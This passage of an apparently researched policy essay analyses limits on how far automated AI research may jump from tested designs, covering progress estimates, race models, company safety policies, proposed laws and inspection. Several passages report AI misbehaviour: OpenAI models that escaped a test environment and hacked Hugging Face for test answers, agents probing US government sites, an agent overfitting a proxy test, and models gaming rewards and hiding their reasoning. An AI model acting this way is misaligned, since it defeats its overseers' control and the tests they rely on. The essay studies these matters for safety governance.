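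| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, by logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller improvements they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain to the two largest changes, which they group together because both help more at larger scale. Replacing an LSTM with a Transformer is a jump on almost any distance measure, but a developer could reach the better balance between model size and training text gradually, by halving the model's size and doubling the text, testing the result and repeating. The share of the gain that the strategy puts at risk is therefore closer to 72%, the Transformer's share. Without the Transformer, the 3,360-fold gain would have been about tenfold.

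The estimated 352-fold advantage of Transformers over LSTMs probably overstates what would have been lost without them. Researchers would have put more work into improving LSTMs. They had also been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, three years before the Transformer removed the recurrence, so part of the change came in smaller steps. The estimate is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, where the measured advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

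*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that fast growth in compute may have led researchers to develop methods that work best at large scale. With less compute, they might have found different improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) disagrees more directly and attributes most efficiency gains to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

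Patel and Han (2026) give a newer estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with combinations of the public model recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. A developer could replace a tenth of a dataset at a time, so the limit would mostly delay the gains from data rather than block them. However, even a small change in data can badly alter a model's behaviour.

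Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, two years after the Transformer appeared, so it leaves out the biggest jump. A limit on distance would have prevented far more progress in 2016 than in 2019. There may have been another large jump since then. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but neither study counts this gain.

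### Delay

Suppose a better design is 20 radii away and each step needs a two-week test. Getting there takes 40 weeks. If the developer jumped straight to the design and tested it for six weeks, they would have it 34 weeks sooner.

The effect of falling those 34 weeks behind depends on how fast the field's efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a developer that far behind would need about twice the compute to match the field. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, it would need 1.3 times the compute, and at the sixfold rate that *From AGI to ASI* cites, it would need 3.2 times.

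All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that different assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year match only by coincidence, because they measure different things.

The loss from delay is usually smaller than this, because some of the intermediate designs will be improvements that the developer can use immediately. The loss also depends almost entirely on how long the tests take. For a model that trains in five minutes and needs only automated tests, 20 steps might take an afternoon.

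### Exclusion

A delay ends eventually, but only if every design along the way passes the acceptance gate. Suppose seven designs lie in a row, one unit apart:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance score | 70 | 64 | 55 | 50 | 62 | 80 | 90 |
| Safety tests passed | 97% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

The current design is at position 2, the radius is two units, and the gate accepts only designs that score higher and pass at least 95% of the safety tests. The agent can try positions 3 and 4, but both score lower, so it stays at 2 however long it searches and never gets the extra 20 points at position 8. A radius of four wouldn't help, because position 6 also fails the gate. With a radius of five, the agent could move to position 7 and then to 8.

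The developer could instead relax the gate and let the agent go through positions 4 and 6. But that would mean building on designs that the developer has just found to be unsafe as well as worse at their job. If they were only worse at their job, going through them would be harmless, since nobody has to use them.

Research agents run into the performance version of this problem. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that a loop which keeps or discards one change at a time can't combine two ideas that fail separately but would work together. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The most successful model, Claude Fable 5, eventually ran out of single changes that helped and began testing pairs of changes that were worse individually but better together. If each change measures one unit,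 a radius of two would allow such a pair, as long as the agent can propose both changes at once. The limit excludes a design only when the stretch of bad designs between it and the tested ones is wider than the radius.

### Ways to reduce the loss

A developer can widen the radius after each success. If it doubles every time, the agent covers the 20 radii in steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, which takes ten weeks instead of 40. But a mistake can then take the agent much further. If designs beyond some point are dangerous and the tests don't detect the danger, the agent can go at most one radius past that point with a fixed radius, but could go eight past it with doubling. Capping the radius at four times its original size keeps most of the benefit, taking 14 weeks. Widening after successes doesn't help with exclusion, because at position 2 in the example every nearby design fails and the radius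 never grows.

The developer could also let the agent train any design below a certain size and apply the limit only when scaling up. A new architecture that does well with 50 million parameters could then quadruple in size at each step, reaching about 51 billion after five steps. Karpathy expects the leading labs to work roughly like this, with agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones.

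Testing an unfamiliar architecture in a small model and then scaling it up is somewhat less safe than staying near tested designs, because a small model may show no sign of a dangerous ability that appears at larger sizes. The developer could check for such abilities at each increase in size, but would not have a long record of how the architecture behaves.

Small tests can also mislead about performance. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, two training techniques hurt a model with 5.8 million parameters but helped one with 22 million, while a third helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The larger model also had a harder dataset, so size may not fully explain the difference. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, so a small test would lead researchers to reject them.

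A quick test can also be too easy to pass. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes an agent that made a bold architectural change and raised its score on a quick proxy test to 0.985. The design failed the full evaluation because the agent had tailored it to the proxy. The paper suggests that a proposal for a new architecture should state which intended constraint it preserves, and that the design should pass basic checks on inputs of different shapes.

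The developer could also let the agent experiment with any design and limit only which designs are adopted. This deals with exclusion best. In the example, the agent could train the design at position 8, and the developer would learn that staying at position 2 means giving up 20 points. The developer could then decide whether that gain justifies the longer tests that distant designs need.

Free experiments are safe only with weak or very well isolated models. Such experiments also give the agent more chances to find a design that passes the safety tests by luck or by exploiting a flaw in them. If each unsafe design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, an agent that tries 700 of them has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that passes.

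Safdar and Saadeldin suggest some changes that would give up less safety. An agent could develop several good designs in parallel, return to an earlier branch when it gets stuck, or set aside some experiments for combining ideas that failed separately. Each experiment could still start from a tested design, so the main drawback would be extra testing. Safdar and Saadeldin based these suggestions on a single run and haven't yet tried them.

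### Jumps that would have failed anyway

Large changes often fail, and a developer who blocks one that would have failed loses nothing and saves the compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on about 10,000 runs by two agents, which used around 14,000 GPU hours. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, and they beat the human record of the time. In one phase, when every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. In the company's later experiment with 18 models, no run produced a fundamentally new method, although newer models may do better.

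Some of these failures came more from the agents than from the ideas. Prime Intellect noticed that an agent testing a new training method didn't always readjust the learning rate first, so it gave up on some directions too early. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did no worse with larger changes, succeeding in 38% of its experiments when most of them changed the code and 36% when most changed only settings. But many of the code changes came from published papers, so other researchers had already shown that they could work elsewhere.

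A rough calculation shows when staying near tested designs is worthwhile. Suppose a small change takes one day to try and has a 30% chance of improving efficiency by 1%, so a day of experiments gains 0.3% on average. A jump takes ten days, because the agent has to readjust everything else, and it works one time in 20. To match the small changes, a successful jump would have to improve efficiency by 60%. Most new ideas fall far short of that, and a limit that blocked them would save the developer money. But the Transformer cut the compute needed to about an eighth, even in Gundlach and colleagues' less favourable comparison. A gain that large would justify trying jumps even if only one in 200 worked.

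## Competitive pressure toward larger jumps, and rules that would bind everyone

A developer without rivals can decide whether to make a jump by weighing the gain against the time it takes. If it has rivals, it also has to consider what it loses if another company jumps first, as Boeing had to when Airbus put new engines on the A320. Staying near tested designs can then be a bad choice for each company, even if all of them would be better off if they all did so.

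### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 10. Each can be cautious and stay inside the trust region, or jump outside it. If both make the same choice, they split the prize evenly. If only one jumps, it can expect 8 and its rival 2. Each jump has a 10% chance of causing an accident, in which case each developer loses C. If both jump, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and each loses C only once, even if both jumps cause accidents.

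With C at 20, a developer's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays cautious | Rival jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay cautious | 5 | 0 |
| Jump | 6 | 1.2 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by jumping, whatever the other does, so both jump and get 1.2 each. They would have gotten 5 each if both had stayed cautious.

A larger C can change each developer's best choice. Jumping brings a developer 3 more of the prize (8 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 2). Against a cautious rival, it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident, so it is worthwhile only if C is below 30. Against a rival that jumps, it adds 9 points, because the two accidents would sometimes coincide, so it is worthwhile as long as C is below 33.3. Between 30 and 33.3, each developer does best by copying the other, so both will stay cautious if they trust each other to do so and jump if they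 don't. Above 33.3, caution is best whatever the rival does.

C includes only the developers' own losses. If an accident also causes outsiders a loss of 1,000, two jumps cause them an expected loss of 190, but the payoffs in the table stay the same. Liability law could change those payoffs by making the developers pay for some of that harm. A fine for jumping would also work. With C at 20, jumping is worth at most 1.2 more than caution, so any expected fine above 1.2 would make both developers cautious.

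The developers may also disagree about the risk. With C at 20, a developer who puts the chance of an accident at 20% per jump would stay cautious whatever its rival did, while one who puts it at 10% would jump. The more optimistic developer then exposes both to the risk, and its optimism may well come from a mistake.

If the same developers play many rounds, each can threaten to stop being cautious once the other jumps. Jumping raises a developer's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 3.8 in every later round, so the threat works if the chance of another round is above about 21%. But the developers have to notice each other's jumps, and a big enough jump might settle the contest for good, leaving no later round in which to retaliate.

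### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this kind of pressure among any number of teams. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, to 1, where it minds a rival's safe success as much as a disaster.

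Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake it, and that level is then the second team's chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, so overtaking is worthwhile if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to that level. With e at 1, the chance of disaster is 70% if the lead is 0.3 and 40% if it is 0.6.

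If no team knows any skill level, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller. These formulas give the following average chances of disaster when e is 1:

| Range of skill, μ | Teams | No team knows any skill level | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 45% |

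The risk rises with the number of teams and with the amount of information they have. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, but without any information it can't tell whether cutting them would make a difference. The risk is much lower when skill varies widely among teams, because each team then gains less by skimping on safety.

The finding about information counts against the hope that openness will slow the race, but it concerns knowledge of rivals' abilities. The model doesn't let teams make agreements or react to one another's precautions. In the game above, with C between 30 and 33.3, seeing that a rival is cautious makes caution worthwhile. A rule that limits everyone's steps therefore requires information about whether companies comply, preferably without revealing to each company how far ahead or behind it is.

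### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best estimate of the current pace comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's main result was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, published on 5 November 2026. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

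METR plotted benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and found that since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. People still direct most of that research. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

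The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress unless most of the extra work matters little or something else limits the research.

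The philosopher Toby Ord read the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main part. METR also repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly always got a speed-up of about two.

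Other doubts are harder to settle. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. METR measured tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation. Anthropic also uses compute to run its models as coders and experimenters, and every leading lab has increased that use enormously. The faster progress may therefore depend on spending that can't keep growing at the same rate.

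METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence, so a factor of two is best treated as a credible judgment by people who saw much more of it than anyone else. Even Ord's figure would be a large change in one year.

The faster the field moves, the more compute a developer needs to make up for a delay. In the earlier example, a developer who took small steps fell 34 weeks behind and needed about twice the compute to keep up with a field whose efficiency triples every year. That developer would need 2.7 times the compute if the field moved 1.4 times as fast, and 4.2 times if it moved twice as fast. These estimates treat benchmark progress and efficiency as the same thing, which is only roughly right. The developer can offset some of the loss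 if AI also speeds up its safety tests, but tests that depend on people reading transcripts, or on months of use, won't get much faster.

### What companies have promised and done

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has included an exception for competition since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

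This is close to the copying strategy in the game. It may be sensible if the alternative is to lose to a reckless rival, but it also lets the least careful developer loosen the rules at other companies. The judgment about overall risk also invites motivated reasoning, because once one dangerous system is available, a second can always seem to add little risk.

Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates the precautions Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

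Companies have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Holding back the largest run closely resembles the strategy of staying near tested designs, applied to scale. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

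OpenAI paused training in September after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. This was its second pause in three months, and it said it expected to need more (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

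These pauses had real drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security significantly delayed research, and that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. But each pause followed a public incident, so the pauses show that a leading company will stop for a while when something has visibly gone wrong. Stopping then is easier to justify to investors and staff than refusing a promising design because it is too far from the last one.

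By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies were being careful enough. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes what Axios learned from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions there. Many staff thought the strongest internal models might be too powerful to release. They worried that reinforcement learning was teaching models to game their rewards, and that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

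Both companies told Axios that safety could slow their releases. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. The people Axios spoke to may not be typical of either company, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they are among the few who have seen how the unreleased models behave.

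### Spending a lead on safety

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that safety work needs lead time. A company several months ahead can stop making its models more capable for a while and use them for safety research without losing first place, while a company with no lead has to do its safety work as it races to keep up. An international agreement could give every company years for safety work.

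On this view, a careful company can raise the risk by falling behind. If the most careful company spends more time than its lead allows, a less careful one will build the next dangerous system. The careful company will also have weaker models for its safety research and less influence over governments and other labs. So a limit on step size that only one company follows might increase the overall risk, even if it makes that company's models safer.

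The race model leads to a similar conclusion, because the leader in it takes more precautions when further ahead. A company with a 34-week lead could take the delay in the earlier example once without falling behind. If its rivals are now moving twice as fast as when the lead was measured, they would catch up in 17 weeks.

A leading company that always stayed very close to tested designs could use up its lead before reaching the designs that most needed caution. A careful leader should therefore save its delays for very large training runs, where they do the most good.

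OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors can each argue that they are the careful ones and that the world is safer if they stay ahead. If they all act on this argument, they create the race they wanted to avoid. The argument is strongest for a company that can say in advance what it will do with its lead and when it will stop, and that lets outsiders check whether it did.

Greenblatt has recently become more worried about how much time is left. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt had expected much less speed-up in 2026 than METR found, and now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is considerably more likely. If he is right, a lead of several months is a large share of the time left.

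### Rules based on compute

A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the reason to make larger jumps before competitors do. The simplest version limits the size of training runs. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum calls for rolling thresholds, meaning a legal limit on training size that rises over time.

Suppose the law allowed up to three times the compute of the largest model that had been in use for six months without a serious incident. The ceiling could then rise at most ninefold a year. This rule would be an anchored region with regular reviews, except that the whole industry would share the anchor.

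Such a rule measures distance in training compute, which is easy to define and hard to hide but is a poor guide to how a design will behave. If efficiency triples every year, a ninefold rise in compute over a year amounts to a 27-fold rise in what the compute can achieve. A developer could also switch to a new architecture without exceeding the ceiling. Because the ceiling is set relative to the industry's largest model, a company whose biggest run was 100 times smaller could go straight to the limit with a design nobody else had tested.

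A shared ceiling would also let competitors catch up while the leader waits. In the race model, a smaller lead means fewer precautions. A ceiling on size therefore has to come with safety requirements for runs below it, or companies may compete by cutting corners on those runs.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from 2024, required a new comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, which a simple compute ceiling does not. The six-month rule guarded against drift, because many small improvements would eventually trigger a test even if none used much compute.

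Doubling a model's size and its training text takes about four times the effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer reaches a fourfold increase in effective compute about every seven months. At twice that speed, it would take a little over three months. But effective compute is hard to estimate, with tenfold disagreements about efficiency, and the trigger led only to more tests, so it didn't stop anyone from training a model 100 times larger.

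The current policy relies less on such triggers. Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every few months and to assess whether a new model is significantly more capable than those the last report covered. Capability is closer to what matters than compute is, but assessing it depends more on the company's judgment, and the company can do so only after training the model.

The policy also has a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI helped it to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. When a value is that close to a threshold, small choices about measurement can determine which side it falls on, so a company could stay below the threshold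 without anyone cheating.

Anthropic then told investors, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. A later filing said it had. The threshold measures a whole company's pace, so it doesn't distinguish a hundred small steps from one big one.

### Rules based on risk and ability

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the rule for medical devices. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets them skip some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outside experts, if they can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must not raise materially different risks, and it must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of ability. It must also have no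 known differences in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The reference must generally have gone through the full assessment itself. That should prevent the long chains of comparisons that led to the ASR hip. Comparisons under the code are also between complete models, whereas the FDA could match a device's features with those of several predicates.

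Distance here means the expected difference in risk, which a developer has to infer from quick tests and the differences it knows about. The model fine-tuned on bad legal advice, for example, might score no higher on any test of ability, so a developer would disqualify it only after looking for a change in its tendencies.

The exemption is also limited to models that are no more capable than the reference, such as smaller or cheaper versions. A research agent looks for improvements in ability, so its most successful designs would usually not qualify, however small the change. This limit is sensible for safety, but it gives developers little reason to prefer small improvements over large ones.

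US lawmakers are considering a more direct limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. In the game, this liability would raise C for every developer.

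A limit on capability growth would cover gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning as well as from compute. It wouldn't cover changes in a model's goals or honesty, which can get worse while its abilities stay the same. The government would also have to choose the tests used to measure capability. A developer can find out how capable a model is only by training it, so to stop an excessive jump beforehand, an agency would need a forecast. But such forecasts are unreliable, which is the reason for the limit.

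Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If progress continues at twice its earlier speed, developers will make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years. The draft has one Republican supporter so far and is a long way from becoming law.

### Limits based on prediction loss

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure: log-perplexity, the loss on unseen text that Karpathy's research loop also tries to reduce. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. They would promise not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, and would then agree on the next limit.

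Pachocki published OpenAI figures showing that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on the company's main dataset, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Unlike training compute, this measure counts the gains from better algorithms and data. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than compute alone for that reason. But it has a serious gap, because training models to reason doesn't reduce perplexity. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that way, so the two models have similar scores in the same figures despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit based only on this measure would have treated them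 as close neighbours.

The scores also depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI says different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Companies normally compete to report low scores, but under a limit, a company that wanted to keep training would benefit from choosing a dataset that gave its model a higher score.

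Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems, including that limits spaced evenly along the scale could allow bigger jumps in ability each time. Some of the unpredictability in text is irreducible, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, ever smaller improvements in the score may bring ever larger gains in ability.

His figures also bear on the strategy's basic assumption. Researchers could measure perplexity smoothly for years, yet nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Two designs can have similar perplexity, OpenAI's best single measure of general ability, yet one may be able to do something the other can't.

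### The case for pacing and the case against it

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argue that automated development could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

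The statement's signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but they don't call for a slowdown or specify a rule. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. Signatories quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers planning to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what the tools should look like and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, who led the work on trust region policy optimization, would like the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily.

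In September, Pachocki wrote that AI should develop only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and that voluntary policies may eventually have to become mandatory standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

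Trump objected that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted to stop its progress did so because it was far ahead of China. China has called the pacing campaign a Cold War tactic, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Each side therefore seems to suspect that a slowdown would mainly hold back its own developers. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, which is much less than agreeing on a limit but might help each government learn what the other fears.

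Ball makes a more detailed case against the way people now argue about self-improving AI. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and carries out its successor's development on its own. Weak recursion is normal, since railways carried the materials for more railways and software engineers use software to write software. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion, because people still appear to choose the goals and specify many of the tasks.

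He concludes that governments should not ban the use of AI to improve AI, because a ban would remove the benefits along with the danger. The same abilities that make models dangerous in chemistry, biology and computer security could help develop new materials and medicines and fix insecure software. Every leading company's safety plan also depends on using AI to monitor agents, defend the company's systems and study how models work.

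Most of this argument doesn't apply to a limit on step size. A developer could still use thousands of research agents, and the limit would restrict only which designs they build or adopt. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever within about a year and significantly raise the risks. Progress that fast is enough to create the problem the strategy addresses, because tests can fall behind whether people or agents choose the next design.

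His point about benefits is harder to answer. A rule that delays a dangerous model also delays whatever good it would have done, and the people who would have benefited have no say in the decision. The weight this deserves depends on how long the delay lasts and how likely it is to prevent a disaster. It seems easy to justify a delay of a few months to test one very large model, but not an indefinite limit at every scale.

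Ball also supports several measures that a limit would need. He would have outside evaluators work inside the largest companies and require those companies to disclose serious incidents and undergo audits of their safety practices. People on both sides could therefore agree to set up these checks before they agree on what the limit should be.

### Checking step size inside a company

A limit that nobody can check gives an advantage to whoever breaks it. In the game, with C at 20, a fine of just over 1.2 deters a jump if inspectors catch every one. If they catch only one jump in four, the fine has to exceed 4.8. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 12, which is more than the whole prize.

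METR's investigation shows what outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. METR had internal test scores, records of algorithmic progress, figures for training compute, and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could reveal only that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

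Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining the cause of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This reasonable concern would arise with every inspection of step size, because a full description of how a new design differs from the last one would help rivals. Inspectors would therefore have to see the details and publish only a verdict.

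The verdict is more credible when the inspectors reach it independently of the company. In an earlier review, METR (2026) decided that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was low. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A company that measured its own steps would have to make many similar choices about method, and would have a strong interest in the result.

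In one respect, step size is easier to verify than the speed of progress. METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. An inspector checking a single step needs two designs and an agreed distance measure. The developer could store each design's code, settings and data in a form it can't alter later, and a program could compare the designs. A research agent produces far too much for a person to read, but the inspector could focus on the few runs large enough to be dangerous.

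It is harder to prove that a company has no other training runs, because an inspector who sees only what the company provides can't rule out a hidden project. Very large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could compare the company's records with its total use of both. This works best for checking compute, which is the measure least informative about a system's behaviour. It doesn't reveal an unusual architecture or a dangerous dataset.

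Smaller jumps are therefore likely to escape notice, and so are jumps made by changing the data or the method of reinforcement learning. Inspectors inside the company could catch some of them by reading the records of its main research projects and talking to staff, who may be the first to notice when a design has gone beyond what anyone tested. Amodei and Altman both said in September that they supported independent evaluators with this kind of access. If a government doesn't admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories, other countries would have to rely on chip counts and power use. They could tell from these that a rival has trained something large, but not how far it is from anything tested before.
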